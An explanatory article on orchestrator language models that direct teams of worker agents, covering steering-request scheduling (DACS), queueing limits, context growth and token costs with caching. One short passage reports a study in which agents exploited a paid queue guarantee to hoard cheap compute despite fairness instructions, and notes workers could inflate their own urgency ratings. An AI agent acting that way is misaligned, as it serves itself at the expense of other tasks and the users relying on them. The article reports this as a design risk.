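# Central orchestrators for teams of language-model agents: steering requests, context growth and coordination cost

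## How a central orchestrator directs worker agents

An orchestrator is a language model that directs other AI agents. It splits a large task into parts, assigns each part to a worker agent, answers the workers' questions, and combines their results. The workers run at the same time, so a team can finish sooner than a single agent working through the parts in order. Programmers use such teams to write and review code, track down bugs, and survey research. Unlike an office manager, the orchestrator has to reread all of its earlier correspondence before answering each message, and this rereading accounts for a good part of what these teams cost.

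### Agents, tokens and the context window

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, define an AI agent as a system that interacts with an environment through observation and actions, often in pursuit of a specified goal. A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so a language-model agent relies on ordinary software around the model to observe and act. The model writes a plan and names a step, such as opening a file or running a test. The software carries out the step and adds the outcome to the text, and the model reads the longer text and writes the next step. This cycle repeats until the task is complete or the software reaches a limit and stops it. A program that follows a fixed sequence of steps is more predictable than an agent, but it handles unforeseen situations poorly.

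Models take in and produce text as tokens, which are often shorter than a word. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is four characters to a token, or 100 tokens to 75 words. These are estimates, because spelling, capital letters and even a leading space can change how text is split. Providers bill by the token. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 3,000-word document of about 4,000 tokens costs about three cents as input and sixteen cents as output.

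The context is all the text a model has to work from in one call, meaning one request and its reply. The context window is the most text a call can hold. OpenAI counts the input, the output and any reasoning the model writes before answering toward that limit. Anthropic says that instructions, earlier messages, documents, tool results and tool definitions all take up room. Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, so a small team that exchanges short messages will not fill it soon. But text that fits in the window still costs money to process, and the model may not pick out the right part of it.

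Nothing carries over from one model call to the next. OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless", so to continue a conversation, the developer's software resends the earlier messages with the new one. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the greeting "Hello, Claude" comes to 12 tokens of input, and the model replies. The user then asks for a description of language models. This second request contains the greeting, the reply and the question, so its input comes to 30 tokens, although only the question is new.

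The same thing happens with an orchestrator on a larger scale. If a worker's question and the orchestrator's answer total 300 tokens and stay in the orchestrator's record for 40 more calls, the model reads 12,000 tokens of input for that exchange. At Fable 5.2's price, that costs about ten cents, compared with a quarter of a cent for a single reading. The amount is trivial for one exchange, but every exchange adds its own, and the earlier a message enters the record, the more often the model reads it.

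Since November 2026, Anthropic has offered message threads, a test feature that keeps the conversation on its servers so that the developer's software sends only new content with each request. This makes requests smaller and replies quicker to start, but the model still works from the whole conversation. OpenAI has a comparable feature but still bills for all earlier input tokens in the conversation.

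Caching lowers the price more. The provider stores its processing of a stretch of text and charges less when the same text is sent again. For its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model, Anthropic charges a twentieth of the ordinary input price for cached text, plus a separate charge for storing it. Cached text still takes up space in the context window. The discount also depends on the beginning of the text staying the same from call to call, so an orchestrator whose software swaps one worker's history for another's saves less. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, some workers' caches expire after five minutes by default, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. A worker that waits longer than that for an answer can lose the discount on its own record.

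### A team of three workers

*Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping* (Patel, 2026) studies how well an orchestrator answers questions from several workers at once. Its simplest team has three workers. A code writer builds a binary search tree, a structure that keeps records in order so that a program can find them quickly. A survey writer reviews papers on attention, the mechanism by which many language models relate the parts of a text to one another. A data cleaner fixes the character encoding of a CSV file, which stores a table as plain text.

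At the start of a run, the orchestrator uses the user's request to write a task description for each worker. In Claude Code, a new worker loads this description and the project's standing instructions, but none of the orchestrator's earlier conversation. So if the user mentioned that a table will grow to several million rows and the orchestrator leaves this out of the description, the worker writing the code won't know.

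The three then work in parallel, each in its own context. The survey writer may read dozens of papers, but their text stays in its own record, and the orchestrator's record grows only by what the worker sends. This division of the reading is a main reason for using a team. Osmani (2026), in *Claude Code Swarms*, writes from experience as a programmer that models perform worse as their context grows, and that a single agent on a complex job gets "maybe 60%" of the way before it starts to confuse the details of different steps. That figure is an impression, not a measurement, but the experience behind it explains why programmers use teams even when they are in no hurry.

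The code writer soon has to choose how to list the records in order. It can use recursion, in which a function calls itself for each branch of the tree, or a loop that keeps its own list of branches still to visit. Recursion is shorter to write but can run out of memory on a very deep tree, so the right choice depends on how the user will use the code. The code writer has only its task description to go by, so it sends a steering request, a message that asks the orchestrator for a decision. In Patel's format, the message includes the worker's name, the question, a relevant excerpt from its work, whether the worker has stopped to wait, and how urgent the matter is.

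Software now assembles the context for the orchestrator's next call. This context must include the code writer's task, its earlier exchanges with the orchestrator and the current state of its code. The system's designer decides what to include about the other two workers. A flat context includes their full histories, so the model processes text about attention and character encodings before it answers a question about trees. The alternative is a registry, which lists one short status entry per worker. In the registry, the survey writer appears only as running, with three of five steps done.

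The orchestrator answers that the code writer should use the loop because the table will be large. The software passes this answer to the code writer, which adds it to its context and continues. The exchange is now in both contexts, so the code writer rereads it at each later call, and the orchestrator does too for as long as the exchange stays in its context.

Each worker returns its result when it finishes. In Patel's experiments the three jobs are unrelated, and he measured only the answers to steering requests. In practice the results often have to fit together. Suppose the code is meant to search the cleaned table, but the data cleaner has renamed the column the code sorts by. Neither worker has seen the other's work, so the orchestrator has to find the mismatch. It sends one of them a correction, waits for the new version and writes a single reply to the user.

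### Four ways to connect a team

This team is centralized because every message passes through the orchestrator, a pattern Reid and colleagues describe as a hub with spokes. The design is useful because one agent tracks overall progress and handles exceptions. Relying on one agent also makes the orchestrator a bottleneck for the whole system. If it splits the task badly or gives a wrong answer, the error spreads to the workers' output, and the workers generally cannot see enough of the full task to notice it.

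Independent workers exchange no messages during the run, so a worker that meets an unclear choice has to guess. At the end, a program or a person collects the outputs and may take a vote among several attempts at the same problem, which can cancel out individual mistakes.

In a peer-to-peer team, the workers send messages to one another with none in charge. Reid and colleagues consider this useful for open-ended problems, such as diagnosing a complicated breakdown from several angles, but find such groups prone to groupthink and to reinforcing one another's false claims. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly reports that agents cooperate efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a defined input and output, but struggle as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. This favors an orchestrator, at least with the models of 2026.

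In a hybrid team, an orchestrator directs the workers, but the workers can also write to each other. The data cleaner could tell the code writer directly about the renamed column. The orchestrator then has one less message to handle, but its record no longer contains everything the workers have agreed on.

With N workers, a centralized team has N possible lines of communication, a peer-to-peer team has N(N − 1)/2, and a hybrid has the sum of the two. For three workers, the totals are 3, 3 and 6, so the choice hardly matters, but for ten they are 10, 45 and 55.

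Real products mix these types. Claude Code's subagents are centralized in that they return their results to a main agent that manages all the work, although subagents that the main agent has named can also message each other. Claude Code's agent teams are hybrids. A lead assigns tasks and combines findings, while its "teammates" claim work from a shared list and message one another directly. Anthropic still labels agent teams experimental and leaves them off by default. Since October 2026, Anthropic's hosted agents have also been able to handle larger jobs, such as reviewing hundreds of documents, by writing a program that runs many agents in phases and combines their results. This is also a test feature. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematical project in which a lead had 999 helpers, which were instructed to check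 with it whenever a task was unclear.

A team of agents is not the sensible default. Anthropic sells the tokens that teams consume, yet it acknowledges in *Building multi-agent systems* that developers often use several agents where one would perform better.

### What grows with the team

If N workers make D steering requests each, the orchestrator has to answer N × D requests. The three-worker team makes nine, at three per worker. Ten workers at the same rate make 30, and three workers on long tasks, with 15 decisions per worker, make 45, a load that Patel also tested. His orchestrator attends to one worker at a time, so a request that arrives while it is handling another either waits or interrupts.

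The amount of text the orchestrator has to read also grows. Each new worker adds a task description and partial results, and each answered request lengthens a worker's history. In a flat context, the orchestrator reads all of this at every call, so adding a fourth worker gives it more to read each time it answers one of the first three, even if the fourth never asks a question.

Agents also spend time on coordination rather than the task itself. They write assignments, report progress, wait for one another, and resolve conflicts, such as two workers overwriting the same file. Anthropic tells users to expect more coordination as a team grows and less than proportional speedups from adding workers beyond some size. The amount of coordination depends on how the agents are organized, and agent teams use more tokens than subagents.

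Reducing one of these burdens tends to increase another. Fuller task descriptions should mean fewer steering requests, but each worker then reads the longer description at every call. Direct messages between workers reduce the orchestrator's load but give the workers more to read. If the orchestrator sees only short status entries, it reads less at each call, but it may miss that the data cleaner has just renamed the column the code writer is asking about.

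## Handling steering requests from many workers

While the orchestrator answers the code writer, the data cleaner may also need a decision, and the user may send a message. The software around the orchestrator needs rules for whom to serve first and what the others do while they wait. Patel's method, Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping (DACS), specifies these rules in enough detail to follow step by step.

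### Requests and states in DACS

A steering request in DACS has five fields: `agent_id`, `question`, `context`, `blocking` (whether the worker has stopped to wait) and `urgency` (low, medium or high). In the experiments that used language models as workers, each worker wrote its question in free text after a marker, and the software turned the marked text into a request. Patel allowed these workers at most three requests per task, so these runs did not load the orchestrator heavily.

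The orchestrator is always in one of three states. In REGISTRY, it sees only the short status entries, watches the workers and takes requests from the queue. In FOCUS, it sees one worker's full history alongside the status entries of the others, and it answers that worker. In USERINTERACT, it replies to the user from the status entries alone. Four transitions connect these states:

| From | To | Trigger |
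|---|---|---|
| REGISTRY | FOCUS on the asking worker | A request of any urgency |
| FOCUS | REGISTRY | The orchestrator completes or abandons the answer |
| FOCUS on one worker | FOCUS on another | The other worker sends a high-urgency request |
| REGISTRY | USERINTERACT | The user sends a message |

Suppose the code writer's question about recursion has moved the orchestrator into FOCUS, and the data cleaner then sends a high-urgency request because it is about to overwrite the only copy of a file. The software saves the unfinished answer and builds a new context around the data cleaner's history. After answering the data cleaner, the orchestrator returns to REGISTRY and resumes the code writer's question if it is still open.

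A medium request waits in the queue while the worker continues on a default path, the one it would choose without an answer. The software collects low requests into batches. The rules don't settle what happens when a worker marks a request as both medium and blocking, since a worker with a medium request is supposed to carry on. Patel also doesn't specify an order for the medium requests in the queue.

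Unlike a worker, the user cannot interrupt the orchestrator. A user's message that arrives during FOCUS waits until the orchestrator returns to REGISTRY. Because one high-urgency request can take over directly from another, a series of them keeps the orchestrator out of REGISTRY, and even a message telling the team to stop would have to wait until they were all handled. *AgentRM* (She, 2026), a study of scheduling in agent systems, describes a comparable failure in the agent framework OpenClaw, where background tasks took every available slot and delayed a user's message for more than six hours. Patel has not yet measured how long users wait under DACS. A simple fix would be to let users' messages interrupt the orchestrator as high-urgency requests do.

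### Who decides what is urgent

In DACS, each worker sets the urgency of its own requests, and nothing checks that rating. A worker that marks every request as high urgency gets its answers sooner and makes the others wait longer. It also keeps its full status entry for longer, because the software shortens the entries of less urgent workers first when the context is too long.

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for cheap computing time and could pay for a guaranteed place in the queue. Some agents used the guarantee to take the cheap time repeatedly, which pushed others into slower service or left their jobs unfinished. Telling agents to behave fairly often didn't prevent such strategies. The result shows a risk in letting workers declare their own priority, but it is weak evidence of how often an orchestrator's workers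 would abuse it, because workers on one user's job don't normally have rival goals.

Even an honest worker can't rank its request properly, because it doesn't know what the others need. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modeled several agents that share one person's attention. They proved that no score calculated from each task alone always picks the right question to answer first. In their example, task A is urgent, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the missing information by searching. Task B is a quarter as urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C, which is half as urgent as B and which only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, even though A and B haven't changed. A's agent will probably find what it needs, which leaves the person's next turn free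 for C. Choosing wrongly makes the result only about 4% worse in this case, but the same argument applies to an orchestrator that takes one question at a time.

The software has access to every waiting request, so it can rank them better. Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026), in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, tested this approach at the software company SAP. In their system, a language model reads each incoming business event, such as an equipment failure, and infers its priority from the content. High-priority events spent 14% to 75% less time in the queue than under first-come, first-served. With 200 agents available, the average wait fell from 107 to 56 seconds in one design and from 305 to 79 seconds in another. The agents were simulated and replied faster than real ones, so the relative reductions are more informative than the waiting times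 themselves. Ranking also requires an extra model call, which is worthwhile only if the queue is long enough for the order to matter.

Any strict ranking can leave the lowest requests waiting indefinitely, a problem known as starvation. *Justitia* (2025) shows this with a scheduler that always ran the agent with the least work remaining. When a short job arrived every second, a long job could wait without limit, whereas a fair scheduler kept its delay bounded. DACS has no protection against starvation. The usual remedy is ageing, which raises a request's priority as it waits.

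Ageing has to be strong enough to work. Dhanyamraju and colleagues give low, medium and high tasks 1, 2 and 3 points and add a bonus for waiting longer than average. For a low-priority task on which no work has begun, the formula is:

score = 1 + 0.1 × (age ÷ average age − 1)

The task ties with a new high-priority task, at 3 points, only after waiting 21 times the average. If the average covers the whole queue, a task can wait that long only if at least 21 tasks are waiting, so in a shorter queue it never ties. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 would let it tie after waiting three times the average.

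In an *AgentRM* simulation of 280 messages to ten agents, a plain priority queue starved 220 messages, while a scheduler that periodically raised priorities (ageing) starved none. Ageing probably explains only part of the improvement, because a tenth of the messages hung and held their slots, and the better scheduler also cleared hung messages. First-come, first-served scheduling, which ignores priority, starved 274 messages.

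### What interruption adds

Patel's workers sometimes interrupted one another, but he never compared runs with and without interruption, so the effect of interruption is unknown. It is probably small when answers are short. If each answer takes 30 seconds and ten requests are waiting, an urgent request at the back of the queue waits about five minutes. Moving it to the front cuts the wait to 30 seconds at most. Interrupting the answer in progress saves only about 15 more seconds on average, and the orchestrator then has to reread the interrupted worker's history. Interruption is more useful when one answer can take several minutes, or when a worker is about to do something irreversible.

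Other ways of handling an urgent message are less disruptive. According to GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, developers using its Copilot kit can either insert a message into the agent's current turn or hold it until the turn ends. Inserting it preserves the unfinished work but puts two matters into one context, which DACS is designed to avoid. Dhanyamraju and colleagues' system switches tasks only at checkpoints between agent calls, so an urgent event that arrives during a long call has to wait for the call to finish. They list this delay as an open problem.

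### Working while a request waits

A worker that continues on a default path may have to redo the work. Let R be the time until the answer arrives, q the probability that the default is right, and u the time needed to undo a wrong choice. Stopping costs R. Continuing costs nothing if the default is right and R + u if it is wrong, because the work done in the meantime is lost as well. On average, continuing saves time when:

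q > u ÷ (R + u)

If undoing a mistake takes five minutes and the answer takes ten, a default that is right a third of the time is good enough. If the answer takes only 30 seconds, the default has to be right 91% of the time. A worker should therefore wait when the queue is short and carry on when it is long, but this requires knowing the queue length, which DACS does not provide to workers. The calculation leaves out the tokens spent on discarded work and the effect on other workers that have already built on it. Wang and colleagues did not include guessing and redoing in their model, and Patel did not measure rework.

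A worker waiting for an answer is safer doing work that the answer cannot affect. For example, a code writer waiting to hear how to list the records can write the function that inserts them. Wang and colleagues found that having such work can be a reason to ask sooner, since the answer can arrive while the agent is busy. In one of their examples, one unit of independent work made asking the best first move instead of searching, and the person's chance of having to answer rose from 50% to 75%.

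Wang and colleagues' agents can also keep searching after they ask a question and withdraw it if they find the answer. This option lowered total cost even when it led agents to ask more, so Wang and colleagues warn against judging agents by how rarely they ask. DACS has no message for withdrawing a queued request, so its orchestrator may answer a question the worker has already settled.

### When the orchestrator saturates

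Priority rules mostly determine who waits. The total amount of waiting depends on how fast requests arrive and how fast the orchestrator answers them. Let Z be the average time a worker runs between receiving one answer and sending its next request, and let S be the average time the orchestrator takes to answer. Each worker then goes through a cycle of at least Z + S and occupies the orchestrator for S of it. Even if the requests are perfectly spaced, the orchestrator has no spare time once the number of workers reaches:

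N* = (Z + S) ÷ S

If workers run for 10 minutes between requests and an answer takes 30 seconds, N* is 10.5 ÷ 0.5, or 21.

With more workers, a queue is unavoidable. The orchestrator finishes at most one answer every S minutes, so a full round of answers to N workers takes at least N × S. Each worker runs for Z of that time and spends the rest waiting or being answered. The average response time R, from sending a request to receiving the answer, is therefore at least N × S − Z, and it can never be less than S. At worst, every request arrives behind those of all the other workers, and R is N × S. Together:

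max(S, N × S − Z) ≤ R ≤ N × S

These limits come from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. *Bounds on Performance*, a textbook chapter on computer systems, derives them for people at terminals who share one computer, where Z is the time a person thinks between commands.

For 40 workers, a round takes at least 20 minutes. Each worker runs for 10 of those minutes, so a response takes at least 10 minutes on average. The table shows the same calculation for other teams. It also shows the average response time when running and answering times vary randomly, following exponential distributions (a common assumption in queueing theory).

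| Workers | Lowest average response time | With random variation | Highest average response time | Workers running at once, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 min | 0.8 min | 5 min | 9.5 |
| 21 | 0.5 min | 2.1 min | 10.5 min | 20 |
| 40 | 10 min | 10 min | 20 min | 20 |
| 100 | 40 min | 40 min | 50 min | 20 |

However large the team, no more than 20 workers (Z ÷ S) can be running at once on average. In a team of 40, an average of 20 are waiting, and in a team of 100, 80 are. Delays begin before the team reaches the limit because requests bunch together. With 21 workers and random variation, a worker waits about four times as long for an answer as the orchestrator spends producing it. A designer who wants prompt answers therefore needs to keep the team well below N*.

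The bounds rest on few assumptions. Jain (2010), in *Operational Laws*, explains that relationships of this kind hold for any distribution of service and arrival times. The textbook chapter assumes only that the time to serve one customer does not depend on how many others are in the system. Applying the bounds to a team of agents also requires a run long enough for averages to be meaningful, but a worker that asks only three questions may finish before the queue settles. The orchestrator must also take one request at a time for the bounds to apply. DACS imposes this rule, but language models don't require it. Software could send several calls at once, each with a different worker's history, but the answers might contradict each other.

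The formula for R also depends on workers stopping while they wait. If 40 workers keep working and each sends a request every 10 minutes, four requests arrive per minute and the orchestrator answers two. The queue grows by 120 requests an hour until the run ends. Stopping slows the arrival of new requests, so a system that lets workers continue should instead limit how many unanswered requests each can have.

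### Fan-out in robotics

Researchers in robotics arrived at the same formula when they asked how many robots one person can supervise. They call this number fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from neglect tolerance (NT), the time a robot can work without attention before its performance falls too low, and interaction effort (IE), which is roughly the time a person spends on it:

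fan-out = (NT + IE) ÷ IE

Replacing NT with Z and IE with S in this formula gives N*. If a robot can work alone for ten minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 21.

Olsen and Goodrich divide the effort of interacting with robots into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the instruction. Choosing and understanding take longer as robots are added, so fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, is lower in practice than an estimate based on one robot. They thought that understanding each robot's situation probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. For an orchestrator, the equivalent step is reading a worker's history.

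Software can choose which robot an operator should attend to next, but it may choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot with a broken wheel. If the software always picks the robot making the least progress, it will keep sending the operator back to this one, even though it may be best to abandon it. A worker that keeps sending high-urgency requests about a test it cannot fix could tie up an orchestrator in the same way, unless there is a limit on repeated requests.

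Developers can also use fan-out to estimate how long an answer takes. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood calculated interaction effort from measurements of how long robots stayed active and how many a person could operate. A developer can do the same by adding workers until output stops rising. If workers run for 10 minutes between requests and output levels off at 11 workers, then S is 10 ÷ (11 − 1), or one minute. If the model's replies take only 30 seconds, something else takes up the other half minute, perhaps assembling contexts or handling follow-up questions.

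### Raising the limit

Doubling Z to 20 minutes or halving S to 15 seconds raises N* from 21 to 41. The simplest way to increase Z is to have workers settle more questions themselves. Once the orchestrator is saturated, each 30-second answer lets one worker run for another 10 minutes, so the team loses 10 minutes of work for every unnecessary question.

Wang and colleagues designed a policy that accounts for the delay each question causes other tasks. In simulations, its total cost was 2.3% lower than that of a policy that ignored this delay with four tasks, and 12.1% lower with 48. They also tested it with language-model agents that had to choose suppliers. The two policies performed identically when the person was always available and searching was expensive. When the person was available only a quarter of the time, the saving averaged 11%, though it varied widely across the ten trials.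 Such a policy is therefore worth using mainly when the orchestrator is close to saturation.

Written defaults also reduce the number of questions. If the code writer's task description specifies a loop for any table that may exceed a million rows, the code writer doesn't have to ask whether to use one. The default for an action that is hard to undo should be to hold off. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling agents, treats an action as denied if no human operator can respond while it could still be reversed. The same rule would suit workers waiting for an orchestrator.

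Better questions reduce S. If the code writer lists its options, gives its preference and explains what the choice depends on, the orchestrator can reply in a line. A vague question may need a second exchange. If a fifth of answers don't settle the matter and the worker has to ask again, the average time per decision rises from 30 to 37.5 seconds, and N* falls to 17. *Queue & AI* (2026) makes a similar point about human teams. AI relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing and correcting its work takes less time than doing the work by hand.

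Batching saves time when one worker has several questions. Suppose a request takes 30 seconds, with 20 spent reading the worker's history and 10 answering. Three separate requests take 90 seconds, but one request with three questions takes 50. Batching questions from different workers is less attractive because the orchestrator needs several histories in one context. But if two workers raise the same matter, one answer can serve both and keep their work consistent. Dhanyamraju and colleagues merged related events into one task and raised the share of expected content in the final answers from 34% to 57% in one of their designs. Patel does not specify whether DACS batches low-urgency requests from the same worker or from different workers.

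Some requests don't need a language model. A short program can check whether a file is free or which step comes next, and it gives the same answer every time. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that such fixed steps belong in ordinary code, because a model samples its output and may get even a simple rule wrong. This adds less capacity than the number of requests removed would suggest, because code takes the easy ones and those left for the model take longer on average. If code handles half the requests, Z doubles to 20 minutes for the rest. N* would then rise to 41 if S stayed at 30 seconds, but only to 27 if the easy requests took 15 seconds each and the remaining ones take 45.

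In a flat context, S grows with the size of the team, which none of these figures account for. Suppose an answer takes 10 seconds plus one second for each worker whose history the orchestrator has to read. With 20 workers, S is 30 seconds, and up to 19 workers can be running at once. With 40 workers, S is 50 seconds, a worker waits at least 23 minutes on average for a response, and no more than 12 can be running at once. Doubling the team therefore cuts the maximum number of running workers by more than a third.

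## Calculating how the orchestrator's context grows

Five numbers are enough to estimate how much the orchestrator has to read at each call: N workers, b tokens in a worker's task description, h tokens in a past exchange (a question and its answer), r tokens in a registry entry, and d past exchanges per worker. One worker's history then comes to b + hd tokens. A flat context contains N of these histories. A focused context contains one, plus a registry entry for each of the other workers:

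flat context = N(b + hd)

focused context = b + hd + (N − 1)r

Both formulas leave out the orchestrator's standing instructions and the new question, which take up the same space either way.

Suppose a task description takes 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words), each exchange takes 500 and each registry entry takes 100. Ten workers ask 20 questions each. At the last call, each worker has completed 19 exchanges and has a history of 11,500 tokens. A flat context then contains 115,000 tokens and a focused one 12,400. An eleventh worker would add 11,500 tokens to the flat context and 100 to the focused one.

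With ten similar workers, the focused context is at most ten times shorter, because it always includes one full history. As the team grows, the ratio rises towards (b + hd) ÷ r, a limit of 115 at the last call of this example.

### Totals over a whole run

Suppose that every worker asks one question per round, for D rounds. Each worker has no past exchanges in the first round and D − 1 in the last, so the number it has in each round, summed over all rounds, is 0 + 1 + … + (D − 1), or D(D − 1)/2. Reading one worker's history once per round takes bD + hD(D − 1)/2 tokens over the run, which is 135,000 in the example.

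The orchestrator makes N calls per round. In a flat context, it reads N histories at each call:

flat total = N²[bD + hD(D − 1)/2]

focused total = N[bD + hD(D − 1)/2] + N(N − 1)Dr

Over the 200 calls in the example, the orchestrator reads 13.5 million tokens with a flat context and 1.53 million with a focused one. The flat figure is slightly low because the formula adds new exchanges only at the end of a round. Adding each exchange as it occurs raises the total to 13.95 million.

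Both totals contain an N² term, but it multiplies whole histories in the flat total and only short registry entries in the focused total. Doubling the team to 20 workers multiplies the flat total by 4, to 54 million tokens, and the focused total by about 2.3, to 3.46 million. From 69 workers on, the focused orchestrator in this example reads more tokens of registry entries than of histories, and each further doubling of the team comes closer to quadrupling the focused total too.

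A focused context does much less to limit growth as runs get longer. If each worker asks 40 questions instead of 20, the flat total rises by a factor of 3.5. The focused total still rises by a factor of 3.3, because the orchestrator rereads the asking worker's growing history. Halving each exchange to 250 tokens would cut the flat total to 8.75 million and the focused total to 1.06 million.

The formulas also assume that nothing else gets into the orchestrator's record. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a programming session in which the orchestrator suggested checking on its four running workers. Its tool fetched a worker's entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, when a one-line status would have been enough. This happened twice, and the transcripts stayed in the orchestrator's context for every later turn. Garg had no token counts for individual calls, so he couldn't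 measure the extra reading, but a 30,000-token transcript that arrives halfway through a 200-call run would add 3 million tokens, about twice the focused total for the whole example. He now tells his orchestrator not to fetch transcripts to answer simple questions. DACS avoids the problem by building a new context for each call.

Workers do their own reading on top of this. If the software resends a shared plan to every worker at every step, the total tokens they read from it equal the number of workers times the number of steps times the plan's length in tokens. In the *Token Coherence* (2026) example, five agents, fifty steps and a plan of 8,192 tokens give a total of about 2 million tokens.

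### Keeping the context under its limit

At the last call of the example, a 200,000-token window has room for 17 workers in a flat context and 1,886 in a focused one. In Claude Fable 5.2's million-token window, the limits are 86 and 9,886. The actual limits would be a little lower because the instructions and the reply also need space. Steering requests would saturate the orchestrator long before the registry filled the window.

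According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model coordinated hundreds of subagents in testing, and sometimes more than a thousand. A flat context could not hold the histories of that many subagents if each were as long as those in the example. A focused context for 1,000 workers would fit, at 111,400 tokens, but registry entries would take up 90% of it.

The context builder is the part of the software that assembles the text for each call. In DACS, a registry entry has at most 200 tokens. The builder counts the tokens in each focused context, and if the total exceeds the limit, it shortens the entries, starting with those of the least urgent workers. It follows fixed rules instead of using a model to select what matters, so a developer can work out exactly what text the orchestrator will receive.

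Shortening entries frees only a little space. Suppose the limit in the example is 12,000 tokens. At the last call, the asking worker's history takes up 11,500, which leaves 500 for the nine other entries, or about 55 tokens each. After one more exchange, the history alone reaches the limit. The builder then has to drop or summarize part of the history, and it may remove the decision the worker is asking about. In Patel's scripted tests, the largest average context was 6,573 tokens, far below the model's own limit of 204,800.

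### Context sizes measured for DACS

Patel measured the average context at the moment the orchestrator answered a request. His first experiments used scripted workers that asked about three questions each:

| Workers | Focused context (tokens) | Flat context (tokens) | Flat ÷ focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 561 | 1,191 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 633 | 1,720 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 816 | 2,883 | 3.5 |

The tasks were short, so these contexts are far smaller than those in the example. They grow as the formulas predict, but three of Patel's statements about that growth don't match his formula or his data.

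The focused context grows linearly with the number of workers, although he describes DACS as "sub-linear in agent count". In his formula, each additional worker adds one registry entry. The measurements match this, with the context growing by 36 tokens per worker between three and five workers and by 37 between five and ten. The growth is less than proportional to the team's size. Going from three workers to ten lengthens the context by only 45%, because it always includes one full history, which stays about the same length.

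The reported growth of 25.5 tokens per worker equals the 255-token increase from three workers to ten, divided by ten. But only seven workers joined the team, so the growth is about 36 tokens per added worker.

The measurements imply that in large teams the flat context becomes between 6 and 7 times as long as the focused one, not 20 to 22 times as he expects. A straight line fitted to the flat measurements rises by 240 tokens per worker, compared with 36 for the focused context, so the ratio approaches 240 ÷ 36 as the team grows. His later tests, which used language models as workers, gave a similar ratio of 6.3, with the flat context growing by 457 tokens per worker and the focused one by about 73, although he tested only teams of three and five.

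These limits apply only to runs as short as Patel's, because the ratio of flat to focused context rises as histories get longer. When three workers asked 15 questions each, the flat context averaged 6,573 tokens and the focused one 2,755, a ratio of 2.4. The maximum ratio for three similar workers is 3.

### What the reading costs

*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic lowered the price of Fable by a fifth on November 9. At the new rate of $8 per million input tokens, the example run costs $108 with a flat context and $12.24 with a focused one. In both cases, output adds $1.60 if each of the 200 answers has 200 tokens, plus the cost of any reasoning the model writes first. At the old price, the flat run would have cost $135. Because prices change, the ratio between the two costs is a better guide for planning than either dollar figure.

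Some models cost more per token for long prompts, which makes a flat context even more expensive. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's input price doubles for prompts over 272,000 tokens. With 24 workers, a flat team like the one in the example would pass that threshold at the last call.

Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model, costs 10 cents per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and 50 cents per million for longer ones. With ten workers, the flat context exceeds 100,000 tokens in the last three rounds. The 30 calls in those rounds cost $1.65, more than the $1.02 total for the 170 earlier calls. With a focused context, the whole run costs 15 cents.

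### How caching narrows the gap

Few developers would pay full price for this rereading, because most of the text is the same from one call to the next and can qualify for the caching discount. OpenAI explains that the cache holds intermediate values rather than the text itself. The model calculates these values for each token and reuses them when it processes later tokens.

The values for each token depend on everything before it, so a new prompt can reuse them only as far as it matches the earlier one exactly. Anthropic writes in its guide to caching in Claude Code that a change anywhere "recomputes everything after it". Individual files and sections are not cached separately.

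Saving text to the cache costs more than processing it normally, but reading it back costs much less. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Fable 5.2 at $10 per million tokens to cache text for five minutes and 20 cents per million to read it back, a fortieth of the ordinary input price. Cache reads cost a twentieth of the ordinary price on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and a tenth on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Even at a tenth, caching saves money the first time the model reuses the text, since one write and one read cost 1.35 times the ordinary price, compared with 2 times for processing the text twice.

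The table gives the input cost of the example run. The cached figures assume that no saved text expires and that the software arranges the context to suit the cache.

| Model | Flat | Focused | Flat, cached | Focused, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $108.00 | $12.24 | $3.83 | $2.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $54.00 | $6.12 | $3.25 | $1.54 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $135.00 | $15.30 | $14.82 | $4.47 |

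Without caching, the flat run costs 8.8 times as much as the focused run on every model. With caching, it costs 3.3 times as much on Astra and only 1.35 times as much on Fable, which has the largest caching discount. Half of the focused run's cost on Fable then comes from the registry, because its entries keep changing and the developer pays full price for them at every call.

### Arranging text for the cache

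In a flat context, the software should put all the task descriptions first and then the exchanges in the order they took place. Each call then adds text only at the end, and the model reads everything before it from the cache. If the software grouped the text by worker instead, a new exchange for the first worker would shift the histories of the other nine, and the model would have to process them all again. On average, the model would have to reprocess about 44% of the context after a new exchange. On Fable, grouping by worker would raise the cost of the flat run from about $4 to more than $60.

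A focused context should start with the asking worker's history and end with the registry. The developer also has to mark the end of the history as the point up to which the provider saves the text. Anthropic's automatic setting places this mark at the end of the prompt, after the registry. The text up to that point differs at every call, so the developer would pay the higher price for saving it each time and never reuse it. The focused run would then cost $15.30 on Fable, more than with no caching.

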